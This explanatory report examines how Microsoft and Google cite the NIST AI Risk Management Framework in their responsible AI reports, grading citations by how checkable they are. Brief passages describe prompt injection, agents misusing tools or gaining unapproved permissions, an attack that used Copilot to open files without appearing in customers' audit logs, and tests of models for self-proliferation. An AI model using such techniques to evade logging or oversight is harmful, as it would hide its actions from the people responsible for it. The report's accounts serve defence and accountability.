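# How large AI developers cite the NIST AI Risk Management Framework in transparency and safety reports

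## What the NIST framework asks for and what citing it can mean

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF) in January 2023 as a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops standards and measurement methods, and it has no regulatory power over AI companies. Any organisation that builds, buys or uses AI systems can apply the framework. Large AI developers, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and xAI, cite it in annual reports, legally required safety documents and answers to international questionnaires.

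A company's citation of the NIST framework raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the company names the framework, whether its processes follow it, and whether those processes would exist if NIST had never written it. A sentence in a company report usually answers only the first. How much it helps answer the second depends on how the company words the citation and how much the framework demands, which is less than its official origin might suggest.

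### Origin and contents

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the agency then issued a formal request for information, held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST meant the framework to suit organisations of every size and sector, which accounts for much of its general language.

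The framework has two parts. In the first, NIST discusses how to think about AI risk and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair. The second part contains the recommendations. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups them under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), which divide into 19 categories and then 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome for an organisation to reach.

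| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and builds a culture of attention to risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Describes the system, its uses and the people it may affect, and identifies risks | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat and how, and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

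Under Govern, a bank that wants an AI system to screen loan applications names the people responsible and writes the rules they work by. Under Map, its staff describe the system's purpose, the applicants it will affect and the harm it could do them, and make a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, they test for errors, security weaknesses and bias before launch and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, they decide whether to launch, rank the risks that the tests revealed and prepare a way to switch the system off. NIST expects most users to start with Govern and then Map, but says they may take the functions in any order once a governance structure exists, and should keep returning to them for as long as the system runs.

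Map 1.1 covers the "prospective settings in which the AI system will be deployed". The bank knows who will use its system and for what, but a company that offers a general-purpose model to millions of people does not. Such a company has to interpret the item before applying it, and two developers may interpret it differently.

Govern 3.2, a subcategory on roles, shows how general the framework's wording is. It reads, in part, "Policies and procedures are in place to define and differentiate roles and responsibilities", and it applies to the oversight of AI systems and to work that people and AI systems do together. Either a two-page memo or the rulebook of a 200-person department could satisfy it.

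Under Measure 1.1, an organisation chooses ways to measure the risks it found under Map, "starting with the most significant AI risks", and documents those it will not or cannot measure. NIST does not specify any metrics here. A company can follow this wording while measuring very little, as long as it starts with its largest risks and documents what it left out.

Under Manage 1.1, "a determination is made" as to whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". It sets no test for the decision and does not identify who makes it, although Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about risk. Read on its own, Manage 1.1 is met once somebody has decided, whatever the decision was.

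Some items are more definite. Govern 1.6 calls for a mechanism to inventory AI systems, and Manage 2.4 calls for one to deactivate systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use. An outsider with access to the company could check whether these mechanisms exist, but the company decides how complete the inventory must be and how quickly a system must be shut down.

### What NIST leaves to the user

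The framework's largest gap is that it deliberately sets no risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is prepared to accept. Under Map 1.5 each organisation determines and documents its own tolerance, and under Govern 1.3 it uses that tolerance to work out how much risk management it needs. Measure 2.6, which has the strongest safety language of the 72 items, relies on the same tolerance. Under it, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance" (residual risk is what remains after safeguards). Two companies could therefore get the same results from the same tests on the same model, make opposite decisions about release, and both cite Measure 2.6 in support.

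The NIST framework's Core sets no threshold, such as a test score, level of ability or scale of training, at which stricter duties begin. Manage 1.3 covers responses to risks that the organisation itself ranks as high priority. These responses can include "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting" the risk, so a company may identify and document a serious risk and then accept it.

Companies also choose what evidence to provide. Many of the subcategories call for documentation, but they seldom specify what it must contain, and most of it can stay inside the company. Under Govern 4.2, however, teams communicate about the impacts of their technology "more broadly", and under Manage 4.3, organisations tell affected communities about incidents and errors, though neither item requires a company to publish its test results.

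The framework does not require anyone outside the company to verify the work. Measure 1.3 provides for regular assessment by independent assessors, by company experts who were not "front-line developers" of the system, or by both, so colleagues from another team are enough. Elsewhere in the Core, NIST recommends independent review because it can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, but does not require it.

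NIST arguably had good reason to leave this much open. It was writing both for clinics that buy transcription software and for laboratories that train the most capable models in the world, and no single limit on risk would suit both. But as a result, outsiders cannot tell from the framework alone what a company that uses it has committed to.

A company can neither be certified under the NIST AI RMF nor fail it. Certification needs a fixed set of requirements and somebody entitled to test against them. NIST runs no certification scheme, and it states that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist". Some organisations may select from among the categories and subcategories, while others apply them all, so NIST allows a company to ignore forty of the 72 items. When a company document lists the framework alongside ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems,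 the company could have failed only the ISO standard, because an auditor can certify a company against its requirements or decline to.

A company can say that it "follows the NIST AI RMF", and almost any organised attention to risk would make the statement true. A more specific claim is easier to show false. For example, a company that says it meets Govern 1.6 is wrong if it has no inventory of its AI systems.

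### The generative AI profile and frontier safety policies

Version 1.0 contains little about generative AI, the technology for which today's large developers are best known. Its Core mentions generative models once, in Map 2.1, as one of several example techniques. NIST addressed this on 26 July 2024 with a companion document, the Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile (NIST AI 600-1). A profile applies the functions and subcategories to a particular setting or technology and, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* defines it, depends on the user's "requirements, risk tolerance, and resources".

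The generative AI profile covers twelve risks, which an unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists. Five concern content: false statements presented as fact (which NIST calls "confabulation"), violent or hateful material, obscene or degrading material, harmful bias, and damage to the integrity of public information. Five others concern data privacy, intellectual property, environmental impact, how people and AI systems interact, and components from suppliers. The remaining two are information security and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

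Those last two are the closest the NIST AI RMF comes to the dangers that leading developers call severe or catastrophic. None of the twelve headings covers a model escaping its developer's control, a central concern for some of those developers. Like the framework it extends, the profile is optional. NIST's main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, describes the profile as a set of proposed actions for an organisation to fit to its own "goals and priorities".

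Developers have also written their own rules for severe risks from their most capable models, known as frontier safety policies. Companies began to issue these policies in 2023, and California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026. Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. A typical threshold might be the ability to give substantial help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. If tests suggest that a new model has reached that level, the developer has to tighten its security or add safeguards against misuse before release. Under Manage 1.1 of the NIST AI RMF, a company decides whether to proceed, but nothing in the framework has it state in advance which findings would change that decision, as a frontier safety policy does.

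A developer could present the capability thresholds in its safety policy as the documented risk tolerance of Map 1.5, and its dangerous-capability tests as the metrics of Measure 1.1. That description would be accurate even if the people who wrote the policy had never read the NIST AI RMF. The framework's categories are broad enough to fit nearly any serious policy, so a good fit is weak evidence that the framework shaped the policy.

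### The pending revision

Version 1.0 is still the current text in December 2026, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) quoted the instruction and listed a revised framework among its future work, without giving a date. During the summer, it posted notices on its web pages that a revision was in progress.

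NIST has continued to build on version 1.0. In April 2026, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined an additional profile, this one for operators of critical infrastructure.

The instruction affects the 72 subcategories unevenly. None of them contains the words "misinformation" or "climate". The closest matches are Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing models, and the generative AI profile's headings on information integrity and environmental impacts. Diversity is more prominent. The heading of the Govern 3 category covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, Govern 3.1 asks for diverse teams, and Map 1.2 mentions demographic diversity. Govern 3.2 is in the same category, although its text is about roles and human oversight, not diversity. If NIST removes or renumbers the category, companies that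 have linked their controls to Govern 3.2 will have to correct their tables.

The White House's instruction does not cover risk tolerance, thresholds or verification. NIST may change more than it was asked to, but if it made only the requested deletions, the framework would remain as open on these points as it is now.

In a separate order on 29 September 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, points out that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported in December that some agencies were still using the old term. The framework is still called the "AI Risk Management Framework" so far, even on NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency last changed the day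 after the order.

### Five strengths of citation

Because the framework specifies so little, the information in a citation has to come from what the company adds. The table sorts citations into five levels, from weakest to strongest. The developer in the examples, Larkfield AI, is invented. A "control" is any rule, check or tool a company uses to limit a risk.

| Strength | What the document contains | Invented example |
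|---|---|---|
| Mention | The framework's name, and nothing about what follows from it | "Larkfield supports voluntary standards such as the NIST AI RMF." |
| Claimed alignment | A statement that a practice is aligned with or informed by the framework, without detail that a reader could check | "Our risk process is aligned with the NIST AI RMF." |
| Structural use | A report or a set of internal rules in the order of the four functions | "Chapter 2, Map: how Larkfield identifies risks." |
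| Item-by-item mapping | Links between particular controls and particular subcategories | "Control 14, our register of models, meets Govern 1.6." |
| Outside assessment | The findings of another organisation that compared the company's practice with the framework | "An audit firm compared 40 of our controls with the NIST AI RMF and found gaps in three." |

The scale ranks citations by how much a reader can check, not by how well the developer manages risk. A developer may manage risk with great care without ever naming the NIST AI RMF, or manage it badly despite mapping every item. One document can contain citations of different strengths, such as a mention in the chief executive's foreword and a mapping in an appendix, so each label applies to a passage rather than to the company.

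A reader can infer from a mention that someone at the company knows of the framework and is content to have the company's name associated with it. The mention doesn't indicate whether the company follows the framework, because a company can publicly support a standard, or help write one, without applying it to its own models.

A claim of alignment goes further because it describes the company's own conduct, and the company may have to defend it if a customer or regulator asks. The claim is still hard to disprove because NIST lets users choose among the subcategories, so "aligned" could refer to sixty of them or to six. "Informed by" is even looser, since a company can learn from a document and then do something else. A reader may reasonably infer that the company has some process for managing risk and sees no conflict between that process and the framework, but not that it has any particular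 safeguard.

Structural use shows that someone sorted the company's activities under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. This makes gaps easier to notice, such as a thin chapter on Measure, than if the material were scattered. But the four functions are broad enough to cover almost anything a company does about risk, and an editor can add the headings at the end of a project whose participants never used them. The structure may affect daily work if it appears in internal rules that engineers have to follow, but in a public report it may affect only how the document is organized.

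An item-by-item mapping lets a reader check specific claims, such as whether control 14 exists and does what Govern 1.6 describes. It also shows gaps, if the author is candid about them. Saxton's full mapping, *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), links all 72 subcategories to controls in Saxton's own framework for organisations that adopt AI. It counts 47 subcategories that a control meets directly and 25 that the controls meet only in part. Each row also gives the author's confidence, which is high for 62 subcategories and medium for ten.

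Saxton's page also shows how little work a mapping can take. It records that the mapping was drafted with AI assistance on 9 November 2026 and that the author reviewed it the next day. The result is still more open about its weak points than many corporate documents are. But a complete table is evidence only that somebody compared two lists. It takes a different kind of inquiry to find out whether any organisation operates the listed controls and whether they work. The comparison can also be made long after the controls were adopted, in which case the subcategories describe an existing practice and did not prompt it.

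An outside assessment supplies part of that inquiry. The security firm Coalfire, for example, has assessed Google Cloud against the framework. A reader may infer that the assessor found certain controls in place on a certain date, in the part of the business the assignment covered. The weight of the finding depends on who paid, which products were in scope, and whether the assessor watched the controls in operation or read documents about them, but a one-line citation tends to omit these details. NIST has published no pass mark, so the assessor also has to decide what counts as meeting each item, and another firm might decide differently. An assessor who finds a control in good order will also seldom have reason to ask why the company introduced it. To learn whether the NIST AI RMF influenced that decision, a reader needs other evidence, such as dated early versions of the policy or accounts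 from the people who wrote it.

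## Microsoft's annual reports, organised under the four functions

Microsoft has published a Responsible AI Transparency Report every year since May 2024. All three editions use the function names of the NIST AI RMF to describe how Microsoft builds AI products, which makes them a good example of structural use. The 2026 edition also contains evidence that Microsoft's internal rules now use the names. But Microsoft had written rules for AI, and a review process for its riskiest uses, more than three years before NIST released version 1.0 of the framework. So the reports are better evidence that Microsoft uses the framework's structure than that it needed the framework.

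### The 2023 pledge

In a policy blueprint of May 2023, months after the NIST framework's release, Microsoft recommended that work on AI safety start by implementing and building on the framework. It offered four suggestions for doing so, including commitments of its own. In June, Redmond Channel Partner (2023), a trade magazine, reported that Microsoft had promised customers it would "attest to how we are implementing" the framework. The promise was part of an assurance programme whose details Microsoft was still working out.

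In July 2023 Microsoft and other leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that these built on earlier government work such as the NIST framework, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Microsoft also published its own list of commitments, in which it pledged to implement the NIST AI RMF and to "attest to alignment with it to customers" (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the same pledge as "broad-scale implementation".

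"Implement" is a stronger word than "support" or "align with", but the pledge had no defined point of completion. Without a certification scheme, Microsoft could decide for itself when it had implemented the framework, and any attestation would rest on its own assessment.

Later that year, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit, the British government asked AI companies about nine areas of practice and investment. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) related all nine to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk, and used these NIST terms to show how the company was carrying out its pledge. Microsoft was applying NIST's terms to a list the government had drawn up, and they fitted, as terms this broad usually do.

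### Wording and structure of the three reports

In the key takeaways of its 2024 report, Microsoft wrote that its new approach to generative AI releases "builds on" the NIST framework and the Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook. In another passage, quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report sheds light on the efforts*, Microsoft wrote that its requirements for generative AI "align with" the four functions. According to the company's announcement, *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, the report first describes how Microsoft maps, measures and manages risks during development, then presents case studies of releases.

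A year later, Microsoft wrote in its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that it "leverage[s]" the framework when it develops and deploys generative AI, and that the functions "guide" this work. The company returned to the verb "align" in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

| Report | Microsoft's wording | What the functions organise | Where release decisions appear |
|---|---|---|---|
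| 2024 | "builds on", "align with" | The account of how Microsoft develops generative AI applications | In a part of their own |
| 2025 | "leverage", "guide" | Section 1 of 5, about a third of the pages | In section 2, outside the functions |
| 2026 | "align" | Most of section 2 of 5, about a third of the pages | In section 2, under an added heading, "Release" |

"Builds on" is a stronger claim than "aligns with", because a company can align with a framework by arriving at the same practice independently. However, the changes in Microsoft's wording show no trend, since "align" appears in both the first report and the latest, and outsiders cannot know whether the company chose each word deliberately. The 2025 and 2026 reports do not repeat the word "implement" from Microsoft's 2023 pledge.

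The structure of Microsoft's reports is more informative than the verbs they use to cite the NIST framework. In the body of the 2025 report, Microsoft names the framework in only one paragraph, but then organises eighteen pages under its functions. It also sorts its customer tools and research summaries into mapping, measuring and managing. In the 2026 report, Microsoft makes little use of the functions as headings outside section 2, and describes its own use of AI, its research partnerships and its training programmes under other headings.

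The same activity can also move between functions. In 2025 Microsoft placed its main account of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) under Map, but in 2026 it placed the same team's work under Measure. Both placements are reasonable, because a red team discovers new risks and also tests for known ones, but Microsoft's writers evidently have a good deal of choice about what goes under each heading.

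### What the 2026 report places under each function

Under Govern, Microsoft describes its AI principles, the Responsible AI Standard and the people who apply it. A Responsible AI Council, led by Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, holds quarterly oversight meetings. Corporate vice presidents sit on the council for their parts of the business, and "champions" in the product groups help colleagues follow the Standard day to day. The company's responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with a committee of the board. These arrangements correspond closely to Govern 2.1, on roles and lines of communication, and Govern 2.3, on executives' responsibility. Microsoft says 99% of employees have completed its latest business conduct course, in which responsible AI is a prominent topic, but this figure does not show whether the training changed any product.

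The Map section is little more than a page long. Staff classify each technology as a model, a platform service or an application, and look for capabilities or uses that call for extra assessment. Microsoft tracks dozens of risks in a central catalogue, including risks to security, privacy and users' psychological wellbeing. The main new element is a method of threat modelling for AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Product teams use it to work out in advance how an agent might misuse a tool, gain permissions it should not have, act on corrupted memories or interfere with other agents. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the subject.

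Microsoft also puts its inventories of AI models and services under Map, whereas NIST puts the inventory in Govern 1.6. The difference is harmless in practice, but it suggests that Microsoft used the functions as chapter headings and did not work through the subcategories one by one.

Microsoft gives more concrete figures under Measure. Its AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, compared with the 67 reported for 2024. Over the past year, Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight specialist firms and government research institutes on high-severity risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Its own researchers identified serious weaknesses in common measurement methods. They found that popular red-teaming metrics, and tests in which one AI system grades another, can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.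 This disclosure is useful because the number of tests is informative only if the tests are sound.

Several of the safeguards Microsoft lists under Manage counter prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will read. Others limit what agents can do by restricting their permissions or requiring a person's approval before a sensitive action. Microsoft also includes documentation under Manage, and has published 20 information cards for applications and platform services since January 2026. It says the purpose of Manage is to reduce risks "to an acceptable level", without defining that level. That is consistent with Map 1.5, but readers do not know how much risk Microsoft accepts.

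The last heading covers mapping, measuring and managing after release, which NIST treats as part of the same cycle. In 2025 Microsoft wrote AI incident response playbooks on 13 topics. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions that year, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28% of cases as "not a vulnerability", 21.3% as disclosure of information and 13% as harm derived from AI. It cautions that the data are noisy and the shares show only a general pattern.

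Microsoft describes one incident in some detail. Outside researchers found that an attacker could use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to open files without the access appearing in the log customers use to track it. Microsoft had recorded the activity in a separate system. It searched more than 90 million log entries for signs of abuse, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the log. The account is valuable because the reports rarely describe a control that failed, and because outsiders discovered the failure.

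### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's product teams have to follow its Responsible AI Standard, so the Standard is better evidence of how the company works than the layout of its reports. Microsoft rebuilt the Standard over the past year, with contributions from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams.

The new version has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds and a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its staff or offers on its websites and in its products. Microsoft sorts the map, measure and manage requirements for its own technology into two types. Core requirements apply to every model, platform service or application, with a separate set for each layer. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, agents or sensitive conversations.

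For example, a team building a chatbot that holds open-ended conversations and remembers its users would have to meet the core requirements for applications and also follow the Sensitive Interactions Policy. Under that policy, which is a set of scenario requirements, teams must use techniques to prevent the chatbot from behaving like a human and to help users avoid emotional entanglement, with extra safeguards for young people. When a new risk appears, Microsoft can revise the scenario requirements without changing the core ones.

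Microsoft only outlines the requirements, but if its description is accurate, engineers now find NIST's function names in the rules that govern their products. That is stronger evidence of NIST's influence than chapter titles are. The influence has limits, though. The first core requirement for every layer is to "know" the technology, and "know" is not a NIST term. The Deployer Chapter has its own four objectives, which are to assess the application, deploy it in a trustworthy way, detect and respond to issues, and inform users. A team could match these to the four functions fairly easily, but Microsoft did not use NIST's names for them.

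Microsoft's Standard and its reviews of sensitive uses of AI did not originate from the NIST framework, because both began before NIST released the final version in January 2023. Microsoft adopted its AI principles in 2018, wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 and published a revised version in 2022. The team that reviews sensitive uses has also handled cases since 2019. Ideas may have passed between Microsoft and NIST in either direction before the final release, since NIST took public comments on drafts.

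The framework could have influenced what came later, starting with the generative AI requirements Microsoft added to its rules in 2023. Microsoft's statement that its approach "builds on" the framework dates from the first report after those requirements, and the pledge of July 2023 gave the company a reason to adopt NIST's vocabulary. However, Microsoft does not name the framework among its reasons for recently rebuilding the Standard. It says it wanted rules it could update quickly as technology changed, and it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to check that the new design would hold up.

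Microsoft most likely took the names and order of the steps from the NIST framework and applied them to a programme that already existed. Some controls may also have come from the framework, but Microsoft does not identify any that did.

### The added "Release" step

Microsoft's 2026 report has eight pages on release decisions between the Manage section and the post-release section, about as many as it has on Govern, Map, Measure and Manage together. Most of the eight pages contain case studies. Microsoft presents release review as a complement to the NIST functions. Central reviewers verify that a team has dealt with the risks before its product is released.

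NIST's framework includes a release decision in Manage 1.1, and Microsoft adds a procedure around it. Employees first answer a few factual questions about their product. Software then directs them to the relevant requirements, and specialists from the company's responsible AI community give guidance. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to check that the assessments suit the product.

A product goes through a further Sensitive Uses review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect a person's legal status or opportunities in life, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The review would cover, for example, software that decides who gets priority for healthcare and cameras that could discourage people from assembling in public.

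Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases. The number of generative AI cases was almost double the total for calendar year 2024, which was just over 1,300. More than 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. Of the custom systems, nearly 21% were for healthcare and life sciences and 10% were for financial services.

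These figures show that the process is busy, but not how demanding it is. It is also unclear what the 2,500 counts, because different parts of the 2026 report describe it as reviews of features or products, as releases that Microsoft assessed, and as cases that teams submitted for guidance. A team may submit a case and never release the product, so a reader cannot work out what share of proposals passed.

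The reviews sometimes change products, although a company could satisfy Manage 1.1 with much less. The 2025 report describes Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. Microsoft identified the risk that the tool would state findings the radiologist had not made. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the tool off by default and prevented drafts from being filed in a patient's record until the radiologist had reviewed and signed them.

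Microsoft is almost as vague as NIST about how to decide whether to release a system. Neither report states which test results would stop a release, or who has the final word if the reviewers and a product team disagree. The closest match to Manage 1.1 is in the Deployer Chapter, which has teams document the remaining risk and "the rationale for proceeding". That wording doesn't cover a decision not to proceed. The same chapter does contain one firm rule, which is that nobody may deploy an application for a use on Microsoft's restricted list.

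### An image generator from mapping to release

Microsoft's case studies show how the steps fit together in a single product. A case study in the 2026 report covers MAI-Image-1, a text-to-image model that Microsoft launched in autumn 2025, and its successor, MAI-Image-2.

For the Map step, the developers identified explicit violence, nudity and dangers to children as the main risks. Microsoft describes Measure and Manage together because the developers alternated between testing and fixing problems. They began by removing violent material and images of child sexual abuse from the training data to make the model less likely to learn to depict them.

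Next the team tested the model without safety filters. Adversarial prompts produced some harmful images, as they do with nearly all unprotected image generators. The team then switched on prompt and image filters and tested again with Microsoft's own collection of adversarial prompts. A few results, mostly mild or ambiguous, still needed attention, and the team added more detectors. It then ran a public benchmark, on which the improved filters blocked further images.

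The last round of testing concerned children. The team noticed that the model might draw children when a prompt only implied them, such as a request for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would also block some harmless images. This is the case study's clearest account of a choice between safety and usefulness.

For MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 generated images by hand and found a "very small number" that might be harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft rated the risk as low and kept the existing filters. It says assessment teams looked at the results at every release checkpoint.

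The case study makes it plausible that the team worked carefully. But readers cannot check the conclusion, because Microsoft does not say how many harmful images the first tests produced, what share the filters stopped or how many it would have considered too many. Readers also cannot check the case study on Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, because Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks without giving any numbers.

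Microsoft was more specific in its 2025 report, which describes tests of whether Phi-4, one of its small language models, would guess personal characteristics from a speaker's voice. The model did so in 27% of test prompts. After developers added an instruction not to, the rate fell to 0.4%. Microsoft does not say, however, what rate it would have tolerated.

Microsoft's report fairly describes the Phi team's work under NIST's headings, but the team evidently used other names and a different order. The team follows a five-step cycle it calls "break-fix": it prepares safety data, trains the model further, evaluates it, has a red team attack it, and uses the weaknesses found to prepare better data. Microsoft says that the cycle is grounded in its broader approach to AI risk. The report rearranges the cycle under "Map" and "Measure and manage", so that red teaming, the engineers' fourth step,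 comes first.

### What the reports leave out

In its 2025 and 2026 reports, Microsoft does not mention any release that it refused or delayed because of a review. It would be surprising if thousands of cases had produced none. Formal refusals may be rare because teams withdraw weak proposals early or reviewers ask for changes until a product is acceptable. Microsoft may also prefer not to publish them. The phased launches in the case studies are not examples of such delays. Copilot Cowork, for instance, went to an early-access programme in March 2026 and to all customers in June, and Microsoft presents this as its normal way of collecting feedback.

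The reports also do not give release thresholds. Microsoft says the team behind a customer service agent on its website will "halt deployment if quality bars are not met", which suggests that some teams set limits in advance, but it does not disclose what those limits are. Microsoft has separate rules for the most dangerous capabilities in its Frontier Governance Framework, and teams that follow the Standard's requirements for frontier models should arrive at the same expectations.

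Microsoft also does not link any of its controls to a numbered subcategory, though a reader can easily infer some matches. Microsoft explains in the 2025 report that its AI Red Team works independently of the product teams, so the team appears to meet the condition in Measure 1.3 that assessors should not be front-line developers. The register in which staff record the AI applications they deploy resembles the inventory in Govern 1.6, and the controls for blocking or deleting agents resemble the mechanism in Manage 2.4.

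Outside auditors have checked parts of Microsoft's programme against ISO/IEC 42001, and by 2026 Microsoft held certification for nine products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Copilot Health. Microsoft reports no comparable assessment against the NIST AI RMF. The 2025 report's section on commitments to AI customers covers protection against copyright claims and help with new regulations, but not the attestation that Microsoft promised in 2023. The closest thing to an attestation in either report is Microsoft's own statement that it uses the framework or aligns its work with the functions.

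## Google's annual reports, which used the four functions in 2025 and dropped them in 2026

Google used NIST's function names in only one annual report, while Microsoft has kept them through three. Google's February 2025 report has four main chapters, titled Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its February 2026 report has a different structure and does not mention NIST. Many of the same practices appear in both reports and in a May 2024 paper, which used a third structure.

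### Google's reporting before 2025

Google published its AI Principles in 2018 and built a review process around them. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* described three pillars of governance: the Principles themselves, training and technical tools, and "structures and processes" such as risk assessments, ethics reviews and executive accountability. Google had reported on this work every year since 2019, according to the *Tulsee Doshi statement*, which it submitted to the US Senate.

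On 30 August 2021, Google also sent NIST comments on the planned framework (Google, 2021), so some of the resemblance between the framework and Google's practice may come from those comments. Google did not adopt NIST's headings when version 1.0 came out. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) has chapters on internal governance and risk management, research and tools, products, and public policy.

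In May 2024, between two annual reports, Google published *End-to-end responsibility* (2024), which presents the company's work as a lifecycle with four phases: Research, Design, Govern and Share. Staff study risks in the Research phase and build in content policies, filters and watermarks in the Design phase. In the Govern phase, they assess and test models and products. In the Share phase, they work with outsiders and publish technical reports and model cards, which are short documents on a model's purpose, limits and test results.

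"Govern" is the only name this scheme shares with NIST's, and Google used it more broadly. Its Govern phase included impact assessments, red teaming, a taxonomy of AI risks, defences against attacks and limited releases to early customers. In the NIST framework, these would mostly fall under Map, Measure and Manage. Google named the NIST AI RMF only once in the paper, when it announced that Coalfire would assess Google Cloud's AI risk programme against it.

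### What the wording of the 2025 report commits Google to

Nine months later, in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), Google replaced the phases with NIST's functions. In the announcement, *Responsible AI*, it wrote that the report "is now based on" the NIST framework. This is Google's strongest statement on the subject, but it describes the report. Google did not write that it had based its risk management on the framework.

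The wording in the report itself is weaker. In the foreword, Google describes its methods for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk as "aligned to" the framework. In the conclusion, it calls its whole approach "aligned with industry standards", including NIST's. By claiming alignment, Google commits itself to having some process in each of the four areas that is compatible with NIST's recommendations, but it doesn't say which of the 72 subcategories it applies.

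Google commits to even less when it writes, in two places, that its approach "reflects key concepts" in guidelines like NIST's. In one of those places it lists the concepts, which are the names of the four functions. Any company that sets rules, looks for risks, tests for them and acts on the results could make the same claim.

The most specific phrase is about the risk taxonomy, which Google uses to work out which risks matter for a given launch. Google describes the taxonomy as "building on" the NIST AI RMF and the company's own experience with AI products, which implies that its developers drew on the framework. The categories are consistent with that. Google lists safety, privacy, security, transparency and accountability, and gives a lack of explainability as an example. NIST's list of the characteristics of a trustworthy system covers all of these. However, they are also common headings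 in AI policy, and Google does not reproduce the taxonomy, so readers cannot compare the two in detail.

The taxonomy is also older than the 2025 report. In the 2024 paper, Google said it was refining the taxonomy with research on emerging risks, user feedback and red teaming results, and did not mention NIST. Google may have consulted the NIST framework during a later revision, or it may have left the framework out of the earlier account. In its April 2025 answer to an OECD questionnaire, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Google repeated the sentence about the taxonomy almost word for word, but wrote that it was building on "industry guidelines such as" the NIST framework.

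### What Google placed under each function

The Govern chapter of Google's 2025 report describes the company's rules and launch process. The rules include the AI Principles, content policies, the Secure AI Framework (Google's guide to AI security) and the Frontier Safety Framework. Applications must meet launch requirements that depend on their users and output. One that generates audiovisual content, for example, must include a reliable way to identify the content as AI-generated, such as Google's SynthID watermarking. Executives then review the test results and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. NIST puts this decision under Manage 1.1 rather than Govern, so Google evidently did not sort its material by subcategory.

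The Map chapter mostly covers research on AI risks in general, including a full page of recent publications, whereas NIST's Map function starts from a particular system. The chapter's case study is closer to NIST's approach. While developing AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures and interactions of biological molecules, Google consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as virology, DNA synthesis and national security. It then worked with external experts to assess how likely and how large the model's risks and benefits might be, and to compare the model with tools biologists already had. A council of senior staff reviewed the result.

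Under Measure, Google describes several kinds of red teaming and the evaluation of models and applications. Its Content Adversarial Red Team had carried out more than 150 exercises. Before launching Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google tested the model for self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself), offensive hacking, persuasion and harm to children. Google also describes tests of Gemma, its family of open models, and reports that the results were "within acceptable thresholds" for its internal policies, but it gives neither the thresholds nor the scores.

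The Manage chapter covers filters, safety training, monitoring and gradual releases. Google's example is NotebookLM, a research assistant. The team tested it internally, gave it to 50 outside testers who kept diaries, opened a waiting list in the United States and then expanded to more than 200 countries and territories. The chapter also includes $120 million for AI education, grants for outside researchers and membership of industry bodies. These last three have little to do with treating the risks of a particular system, though they may well be useful.

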